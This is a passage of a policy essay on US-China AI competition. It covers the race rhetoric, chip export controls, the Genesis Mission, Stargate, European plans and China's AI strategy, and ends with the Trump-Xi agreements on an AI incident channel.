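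Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, repeated the phrase there and called R1 a wake-up call (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). Like Sputnik, R1 did not set a goal, so people could cite it in support of policies they already wanted. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said it proved that Trump had been right to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report safety tests. But Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke the order, and did so on the day R1 came out. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, concluded that R1 made export controls on chips more important. Nvidia continued to argue that America would win by sharing its technology with the world.

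The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It opens by claiming that the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. To win, the government would remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres, discourage state AI laws, buy more AI for itself and export American AI to friendly countries. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, objects in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China are not following the same path, so there is no single finish line.

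Race language was common among people who wanted fewer rules. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's worry that if America paused for safety, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (the People's Republic of China). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI more quickly, arguing that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems, which might not do quite what people intend.

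The argument did not always succeed. In 2025 industry groups supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and one trade association called it important in the race against China. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says it is an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything will get it done, but this vote suggests that claim is somewhat exaggerated.

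### One race, opposite chip policies

Describing AI as a race does little to settle whether the United States should sell advanced chips to China. Amodei and Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, both wanted the United States to win but differed over exports. In September 2025 Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Su accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world.

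People who described AI as a race with China had different contests in mind. If the race is to a threshold such as AGI, the United States should sell China as few chips as possible, because each one brings China closer to that threshold. In a race for market share, however, Nvidia's sales to China take business from its Chinese competitor Huawei. David Sacks defines winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. He argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a stronger reason to build its own.

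Which argument is right depends on facts that neither side can easily establish. The case for selling is stronger if Chinese chipmakers need customers in order to improve, and if Chinese developers would find it hard to change suppliers later. It is weaker if China will support its own chipmakers whatever America does, because the sales would give Chinese laboratories more computing power without slowing Huawei down. The case for controls depends heavily on when AGI arrives. A two-year delay could be decisive if AGI arrives within those two years, but if AGI takes twenty years, China has time to build its own supply of chips.

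American policy has moved between the two positions. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It allowed them again in July, the month it published an action plan recommending better enforcement of chip controls. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the reversal annoyed Washington's national security experts. The government then arranged to take 15% of the revenue from H20 sales. In December Trump also allowed sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip.

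### How much of the story came from industry?

In a preprint posted in May 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell traced how technology companies and investors used the idea of a race with China in advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and submissions to government, and what policies they wanted. Liu's article in Transformer is based largely on that research. The table lists some of the preprint's main examples.

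| Year | Who raised China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Fewer limits on technology such as facial recognition |
| 2023 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | Faster use of AI by the military |
| 2024 | A campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests |
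| 2025 | OpenAI | More data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | American Edge Project, funded by Meta | No "patchwork" of state AI laws |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Tighter chip controls |
| 2025 | Nvidia | Looser chip controls |

The companies' requests closely follow their business interests. Nvidia sells chips and wants to export them, while Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones and wants China to have fewer chips. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the government mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a later example, in which technology figures blamed Chinese propaganda for Americans' opposition to data centres.

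This record shows who made the argument, when, and what they stood to gain, but it is much weaker evidence of what they believed. The Air Force had the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, and it may have believed them. People who think AI will decide the fate of nations are more likely than others to start an AI company or invest in one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on the race, and then started a fund that invests in chips, data centres and energy. Either self-interest or sincere belief could explain those investments.

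In the most damaging example, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, according to *The New Yorker*. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Altman was describing a specific project that officials could look for, not giving an opinion about the future. That makes this better evidence about motive than the other examples, though it is still one official's judgement of one conversation.

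Schmidt's motives are harder to judge. He had obvious connections to the industry, and his commission asked for a great deal of public money, but he had been giving much the same warning since 2017. The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) found it unclear why he had become so focused on the rivalry with China, though China's stated goals seemed to have affected him strongly. Several of the critics reviewed by He and Heeks also think that belief in an AI cold war is partly genuine.

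Industry's effect on policy is also hard to measure. California's governor vetoed the safety-testing bill in 2024, but his main objection was that it judged models by their size rather than their uses, so the warnings about China may not have mattered. Liu acknowledges that some advocates of the race have legitimate concerns. She also discloses that Transformer's main funder, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, supported CSET and RAND, two of the organisations that appear to have shaped Biden's approach to China. Industry was therefore not the only source of the race story, and some who spread it worried more about dangerous AI than about profits.

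In the strongest version of the story, China is racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh's broadest conclusion, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, is that this version is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That is plausible, but it would be wrong to say the same of AI competition in general, since China's 2017 plan set its own targets for leadership and Chinese officials say openly that they want to compete.

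### Democracy, autocracy and the clash of civilisations

Some people describe the race as a contest over which values will govern the world. OpenAI told the Trump administration in 2025 that its policies could help democratic, American-led AI prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). In 2024 Amodei proposed what he called an entente, in which democracies would build powerful AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips. Under his plan, authoritarian countries could share the economic benefits if they moved towards democracy, but would face a stronger military alliance if they refused.

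This argument is most powerful when people combine it with the idea that AGI will be a turning point for humanity. A dictatorship that builds AI first gets a few years of extra growth if AI is an ordinary technology, but if AGI determines who holds power for centuries, whoever builds it first may choose everyone's political system. Graham Webster of Stanford University sees an almost messianic story in American accounts of AGI, in which one laboratory leads humanity into a new era, and finds little like it in most Chinese discussion.

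The concern about autocracy has a real basis, since the Chinese government uses AI for surveillance and censorship. But building AI in a democracy does not put it under democratic control. American voters do not choose the heads of OpenAI or Anthropic, and people often cite the race to argue that voters' elected representatives should have less say over those companies. The US government has also been inconsistent about opposing autocracy. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* reports that in May 2025 David Sacks cited the need to win the race as a reason to export advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a democracy.

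Another version of the argument describes a race between civilisations rather than governments. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a 2024 article by Kerry McInerney in *Big Data & Society*, connects this version to the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who predicted in 1993 that cultures, more than states or ideologies, would be the main source of future conflict. McInerney analysed the language of American coverage of the AI arms race in 2022 and 2023, collected through daily news alerts. An Air Force general, Richard Moore, said that America had a moral compass for military AI because it was a "Judeo-Christian society". Another commentator attributed China's supposed advantage in AI to Confucius and to the docility of its citizens.

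McInerney argues that such language revives older fears of Asia. In the 1980s, while Washington worried about the Fifth Generation project, Americans also blamed Japanese carmakers for lost jobs. In 1982 two white autoworkers in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, to death after reportedly telling him that they were out of work because of people like him. McInerney thinks the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage from 2018 to 2022, also confused a foreign government with an ethnic group, though in a milder form. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88% of the people charged under the initiative were of Chinese heritage.

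The article shows that prominent people have talked this way, but not how common such talk is, because McInerney selected and interpreted examples instead of counting them. McInerney also accepts that criticism of the Chinese state's authoritarianism and violence is legitimate, but objects to treating those policies as the product of a culture. A government can change its policies or negotiate over them with other governments, whereas a conflict between civilisations would leave little to negotiate. Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, likewise think the idea of a clash of civilisations is too narrow to predict how the two countries' AI policies will develop.

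McInerney worries that this rhetoric rules out more peaceful alternatives, but so far it has not prevented talks. In November 2026, sixteen months after Trump's administration declared a race for global dominance, Liu and Widder wrote that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping were expected to continue their discussions of AI in Shenzhen.

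## What do today's national AI missions do?

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, pays hundreds of separate teams to use AI in fusion, medicine, chip design and other fields. A year earlier, a congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, but that is not among the Genesis Mission's goals. Stargate, a private data-centre programme that Trump also promoted, comes closer to that aim. European leaders have promised a "CERN for AI", but little of what they have funded resembles CERN.

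### What the Genesis Mission is for

Trump's Genesis Mission order, as printed in the Federal Register, set up "a national effort to accelerate the application of AI" to scientific discovery. The order doesn't mention AGI. The Department of Energy is building the mission's main tool, the American Science and Security Platform, to connect government supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, gave Congress an example of how the platform works (FedScoop, *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*). A scientist asks a question, and the software books time on a supercomputer and analyses the results. It then starts an experiment and uses its results in the next round.

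The order does tell the department to train some new AI, which it calls "scientific foundation models". These are large models that learn from federal data, and researchers can adapt them to many tasks within a science. Such a model might predict how a new alloy behaves, but it wouldn't do most people's jobs. Gil has complained that coverage of the mission focuses too much on AI. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, he describes the mission as "AI for something" and says he asks physicists to consider what AI means for physics, not to make AI their priority.

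On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", having complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. So when the Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence for Science" nine days later, it meant AI in general, not the superintelligence that race advocates have in mind.

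The mission's headline goal isn't in the order either. In a launch letter published by Brookhaven National Laboratory, Gil set a target of doubling the productivity and influence of American science and engineering within ten years, and within five years at the national laboratories. That requires annual growth of about 7% for the country and 15% for the laboratories.

Scientific productivity has no standard unit. Papers are easy to count, but an AI that speeds up writing could double their number without doubling discoveries. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) states the aim as doubling research "output", which the country might achieve by doubling its spending, with no gain in productivity. Gil's team was still choosing its measures in December 2025. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to insist on concrete goals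 and then support the mission.

Some parts of the mission are easier to check. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports three of Gil's targets: quantum computers that aren't prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. But Gil has resisted defining success by any single achievement. At a conference in November 2026, he said that shared tools should help researchers in many fields, though some fields would move faster than others (MeriTalk, *Energy GENESIS*).

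### Who runs it and who gets the money

Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying out the mission, while Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, coordinates the other agencies. Gil, who spent more than two decades at IBM, meets the directors of the 17 national laboratories every week. His authority is much narrower than General Groves's was. More than 15 agencies have joined, and each still works under its own laws and budget.

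In December 2025, the Energy Department announced the first $320 million for the Genesis Mission, mostly for national laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). In March 2026 it invited teams to compete for another $293 million. More than 5,000 applied, and on 22 July the department selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. The department still had to negotiate each award, so selection did not guarantee payment.

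Most of the grants are small, paying $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, enough for a team to try out an idea. In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards, worth $159 million in total, and six more small ones. It counted 297 projects in the mission's first year. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what the winners plan to do. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a "digital twin", a detailed computer simulation, of its experimental fusion machine. A team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that AI models can learn from it. These teams share tools and a sponsor but, unlike the builders of the atomic bomb, they don't depend on one another's results.

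The July announcements also included more than $5 billion in federal commitments. This is the total for all the participating agencies, which are contributing data and research facilities as well as grants, not the value of the 278 awards. The White House did not break it down by agency or year. Kratsios also presented 18 challenges, which include finding the causes of childhood cancer, searching 150 petabytes of space data, and designing parts for nuclear weapons more quickly.

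Companies have also promised help. Partners had committed more than $800 million by July, and industry's commitments reached $2.5 billion by November, much of it as computing time and access to models. Companies set their own prices for these, so the figure may overstate what the help costs them.

Japan, whose computer project alarmed Washington in the 1980s, became the mission's first international partner in June 2026. Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors, describes a joint research effort worth $1 billion in total, in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. It will begin with laboratory systems that use AI and robots.

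### How it compares with the Manhattan Project

Genesis is much smaller than the Manhattan Project relative to the American economy. If agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be less than 0.02% of the economy, about one twenty-fourth of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. The Energy Department's awards to the 297 projects are far smaller. UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*, citing Science News, puts first-year spending at $434 million.

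Private spending is far larger. By Niall Ferguson's lower assumption, four technology companies will invest about $800 billion a year, which is more than $5 billion every two and a half days. Comparing Genesis with the Manhattan Project is a little unfair to Genesis, because Groves had to build his laboratories and factories, while Gil started with 17 laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers.

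### The argument over research money

After a year, Gil was pleased with the mission's progress but told FedScoop that it was "limited by funding" (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office in the Energy Department, partly to support three AI supercomputers. It planned to take the money from hydrogen projects. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, and a Senate draft offered at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. In early December 2026, the department was running on temporary funding due to expire on the 11th.

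Gil has used the race with China to ask for more. At an event in April, he said time was the one luxury the country didn't have, according to *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Yuqing Liu, 2026). But that same month, the administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. The proposed $4.8 billion cut is nearly as much as all the federal commitments to Genesis.

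Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Liu that the Genesis grants were good but no substitute for the NSF, which paid for decades of research behind today's AI. An NSF representative replied that the agency's work complements the Energy Department's and that the two coordinate. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how the NSF would do its part with less than half the money.

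The administration also wanted to cut the Energy Department's own Office of Science by 13%. Biological and environmental research would lose 54%, and a facility that measures the atmosphere would close, as Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*. Gil defended the cuts to science by saying that AI was making research more efficient and that private investors were covering the gap (Semafor's *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China* (2026)). The first reason depends on AI already producing much of the gain that Genesis is supposed to deliver. The second is plausible for fusion, which has attracted investors, but much less so for atmospheric measurements, which are hard to sell. Even in fusion, the head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems warned at the same event that China was far ahead in backing the construction of commercial plants.

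These cuts were only proposals. The president had asked for a similar cut to the Office of Science a year earlier, but Congress gave it $8.24 billion for 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

Some researchers also worry that Genesis takes money from existing grants even when the total budget stays the same. Griffin (2026), in *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, claims that the department was moving nearly 10% of the Office of Science budget to Genesis. That would be more than $800 million, but the call for applications Griffin describes offered $293 million, or less than 4%. The claim comes from the blog of a company that sells help with grant applications, and it looks too high unless it includes other Genesis spending. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), an interview with Gil by AIP's FYI, also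 covered concerns about the rest of the department's research budget. A new programme inside a flat budget has to displace something, so some diversion seems likely even if critics have exaggerated the amount.

### Stargate

Trump announced Stargate, a plan to build data centres for OpenAI, at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1. Its founding investors were OpenAI, the software company Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. They said they intended to spend $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The government put in no money, but Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies build quickly and get enough electricity.

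The plan calls for spending an average of $125 billion a year, about the same share of today's GDP as the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Elon Musk, a rival of OpenAI, immediately said the companies didn't have the money, which Altman denied. By September 2025 the partners had named sites for nearly seven gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors, and said they expected to invest more than $400 billion over three years. A site in Abilene, Texas, was already running, but much of the rest had not yet been built.

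Stargate is closer than Genesis to what the congressional commission wanted, because its founders mentioned AGI in their announcement. But it is not a national AGI project, because it supplies computers to one company, OpenAI, whose American rivals are building their own data centres. OpenAI decides what to train on the computers, and may use many of them to answer customers' questions instead of developing new models.

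### A CERN for AI

In 2018 CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, called for a central European laboratory inspired by CERN. At the end of 2025 the laboratory was still a proposal, with no founding treaty or budget like CERN's.

European leaders have used the name "CERN for AI" for looser plans. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, applied it to InvestAI, a programme that aimed to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. The programme would put €20 billion towards "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission had not chosen any sites by the end of 2025. Gigafactories would follow CERN's model of sharing expensive equipment, but companies would part-own them and use them for their own products, whereas CERN makes its research public.

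Europe has funded more modest projects. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and small companies access to public supercomputers. In November the Commission started a pilot of RAISE, a "virtual institute" that connects scientists at existing institutions who use or study AI. The pilot had about €107 million, less than a tenth of CERN's annual spending.

### One goal, one budget, one manager?

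The Manhattan Project had one goal, one source of money, a general in charge and a test of success that nobody could dispute. Today's national AI programmes each lack at least one of these.

| Programme | One goal? | One budget? | One manager? | Test of success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes, a bomb | Yes, the Army's | Yes, Groves | Yes, the Trinity test |
| Genesis Mission | No, dozens of challenges | No, many agencies and partners | Partly; Gil does not control other agencies | For some parts, not for the whole |
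| Stargate | Yes, computing capacity for OpenAI | No, several investors | No, the partners divide the work | Yes, but only for capacity |
| Europe's AI factories and RAISE | No | No, European and national money | No | No single test |
| A European AI laboratory (proposed) | Depends on the design | Yes, if it copied CERN | Yes, if it copied CERN | Probably not |

Having many goals is not necessarily a fault. In 1983 John McCarthy wanted the government to let researchers propose their own goals and compete for money. Genesis partly does this, though officials choose the challenges. If one project fails, the other 296 can continue, whereas a late computer or a weak vision program could hold up much of Strategic Computing. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the advantage in AI will go to the country that spreads it most effectively through research and production. His view supports Genesis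 better than the comparison with the atomic bomb does. But without an agreed measure of scientific productivity, Congress could fund the mission for ten years and still not know whether it had worked.

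## Are the United States and China racing for the same thing?

China's government also has national AI programmes, but their main targets are wider use of AI and domestic chip production. Its published plans contain little evidence that China's leaders want AGI, although Americans who describe a race to AGI usually assume they do. Some Chinese companies do hope to build it.

### What China's government has promised

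AI Plus is China's initiative to bring AI into almost every part of Chinese life. The State Council (2025) wants the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. AI phones and connected cars count as smart devices, so China could make much of the progress toward these targets as people replace their old phones and cars. The State Council also lists uses for AI in farming, factories, schools, health care and public security, and promises to support open-source models, but it does not include AGI in its targets.

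China's plans for science closely resemble the Genesis Mission. They include large scientific models, shared datasets and research facilities upgraded with AI. China is also building a national computing network that uses data centres in the west of the country, where land and electricity are cheaper, to serve the crowded east coast. The network is for businesses as well as scientists.

In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for 2026 to 2030. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, a newsletter article, translates the plan's only direct reference to AGI as "exploring pathways towards AGI development". The plan sets no date, budget or test for this. The Chinese term may also mean general-purpose AI, which today's chatbots arguably already are. In the forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one commenter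 pointed out that Chinese AI plans had used the term since 2017. Another was surprised that AGI got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

The plan also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among research projects that include polar exploration and a deep-sea station. The system could grow into an AGI project, but its inclusion alongside these projects doesn't suggest a crash programme. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given how well Chinese developers are doing.

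Officials are much less restrained about chips, for which the plan promises "extraordinary measures". Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee that China was pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own chips (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). China has worked on this for decades, but American export controls made the work more urgent. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023.

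Manufacturing is now the main obstacle. The best chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls prevent the Dutch company ASML from selling them to China. Chinese factories use older machines, which need more steps and produce more defective chips. Chan cites a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though commercial use is probably years away. China knows this technology works because others have already built it, as was the case with the atomic bomb it tested in 1964. The chip drive is therefore much closer to a crash programme than anything China has announced for AGI.

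### How American aims compare

The American and Chinese governments have fairly similar priorities, but commentators often contrast American companies with the Chinese government, which makes the two countries look more different than they are. The Genesis Mission applies AI to science, and Trump's action plan promotes exports and government use. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that Trump's administration seemed sceptical about AGI, and that the race to build it was between American companies. Trump has since said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but SI is only the administration's name for AI.

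The companies' spending differs more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, planned to spend a little over $53 billion over three years. On average, each American company would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Government's stated goal | Global dominance in AI | Wide use of AI and self-sufficiency in chips |
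| Companies' stated goal | AGI or superintelligence at the leading laboratories | AGI at a few, products and market share at most |
| Planned company spending | $650 billion in 2026 (four companies) | Over $53 billion in three years (Alibaba) |
| Use of compute | Very large training runs | Efficient models that are cheap to run |
| Spreading AI | Mostly through paid services, with federal help for exports | National adoption targets and many open-weight models |

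Chinese developers make up for some of the missing compute with efficient designs. A "mixture of experts" model uses only part of its network for each piece of text. Developers also store weights as less precise numbers, which makes a model cheaper to run but can make its answers worse. American companies use these methods too, but Chan says Chinese companies depend on them largely out of necessity. Chinese companies also give away many of their models. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

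China may therefore be concentrating on using AI partly because it cannot get enough chips to compete at the frontier. If so, its companies would probably train much larger models as soon as they had enough chips, and the two countries' aims would start to look more alike.

### The case against a single race

*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, counts five races. It separates developing AI from bringing it into the economy and national security organisations, and from shaping the technology that other countries use. A country can lead in one of these and trail in another. For example, a laboratory lead of a few months is of little use to an army that takes a year to adopt each model. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin writes that approving a model for classified American military work can take more than a year, and that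 reports suggest planners used a 20-month-old version of Anthropic's Claude for operations against Iran.

China's leaders can see themselves as competing with America without wanting AGI. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its policymakers take AI very seriously but want to spread it through the economy, as they did with the internet. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy for President Obama, adds that nobody will get "some big memo" when AGI arrives. But he thinks competition is a more genuine motive in China than in the United States, where officials more often use the race to justify policies after the fact.

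Arbel and Tokson argue that developing AI faster can help the other side. OpenAI used Google's published transformer design to overtake Google. OpenAI revealed little about how its reasoning model o1 worked, but releasing it was enough to show competitors that the approach was worth copying. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technologies spread slowly. The leaders in stealth aircraft and ultraviolet chip-printing machines have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage lies in factories, capital and skills that engineers learn by practice.

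Self-improving AI is a harder case for Arbel and Tokson. If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead might grow instead of shrinking. They reply that returns usually diminish, and that progress would eventually depend on hardware and electricity, which could favour China. That is a good reason to doubt permanent dominance, but a lead of only a year or two could still matter a great deal if the leader gained a decisive military capability in that time.

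Graylin proposes replacing the prisoner's dilemma with a game called the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and each can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin compares America to the lone stag hunter, chasing superintelligence while China collects hares, which stand for practical uses of AI. The comparison assumes that America cannot build superintelligence by itself, though its companies are trying to.

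Graylin also argues that rivals who meet repeatedly do best by cooperating at first and then copying each other's last move. This can work when both sides expect the rivalry to continue. People who think AGI would bring lasting dominance expect AGI to end the rivalry, so they have less reason to cooperate now for the sake of later benefits.

### The case that there is one race

A race to AGI could happen even if the Chinese government did not want one. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI. According to Graylin, neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025, so a private laboratory could make substantial progress without a state plan. The state could then step in. Graylin accepts that it can direct companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake.

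Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues in detail that the two countries are competing over the most capable models. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and made it harder for Chinese companies to distil American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China will not match the latest breakthroughs until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the controls have stayed leaky and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Helped by AI Plus, China puts its models to use faster than the United States does, and shifts the balance of power in its favour even though its models are slightly weaker.

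Anthropic concedes a lot to Chan and Graylin in the second scenario, where China gains by using AI better. But it still considers the intelligence of models the most important part of the competition. In its view, more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, and the resulting models help build their successors. Anthropic also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Its main disagreement with Arbel and Tokson is therefore about whether a country can make its lead last.

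Military use is another part of the argument. Anthropic says the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The defence publisher Janes reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems. This is good evidence of military competition, but not of a race to AGI, because coordinating drones doesn't require AGI.

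Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models private. That might be a sign of a more secretive national effort, but the reason could also be commercial. Investors want these companies to make money, and it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download.

Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply in the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of asserting its beliefs with unfounded confidence. Anthropic's figures on chips are easier to check than its scenarios. It cites an analysis that expected Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is right, America has a large advantage, which also makes it harder to believe that China could soon win a race to AGI.

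### What would reveal a hidden AGI project?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign in 2025 of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, and Chan testified in April 2026 that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal. A secret project is still possible. To detect one, analysts need evidence they would expect only if it existed. Drone swarms, private models and talk of AGI are not such evidence, because ordinary commercial and military competition would produce all three.

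A large project would need chips, electricity and people. Good chips are so scarce that the government would probably have to take many of them from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, whose own models would suffer. Satellites could photograph an enormous data centre, but not the work inside it. Leading researchers leaving their jobs and ceasing to publish would be a more telling sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because papers on fission had disappeared from scientific journals. Chinese AI researchers still publish a great deal, including detailed reports on their leading models.

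China's reluctance to buy foreign chips also suggests that its government is not in a hurry to reach AGI. Even after the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government made companies get approval before buying it, according to Graylin. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw "a paucity of orders", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

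China may have felt able to refuse H200 chips because its companies could rent computing power abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. The United States tightened its rules on such rentals in November 2026. If China now approves large H200 orders, that will suggest it cares more about speed than it used to, though not necessarily that it wants AGI.

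None of these signs would reveal a small team with a new method that needed little compute. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also warns that AGI might emerge gradually or in a way outsiders could not observe. The lack of visible signs is therefore stronger evidence against a Chinese project on the scale of the Manhattan Project than against a small one.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in late September 2026. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi called for AI development to remain "always under human control".

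The summit produced two written commitments: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced both in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel in a one-page statement.

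Such a channel could be useful even if the rivalry continues. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and that these systems act so quickly that officials would have little time to check. Xiao favours small practical steps of this kind because the two governments trust each other too little for a sweeping agreement. On the day Xi returned to Beijing, however, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead by at least a year.

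Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new rules on renting chips abroad. Xi said they should coordinate to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed worldwide rules. But the next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he did not say what the guardrails or regulations would contain.

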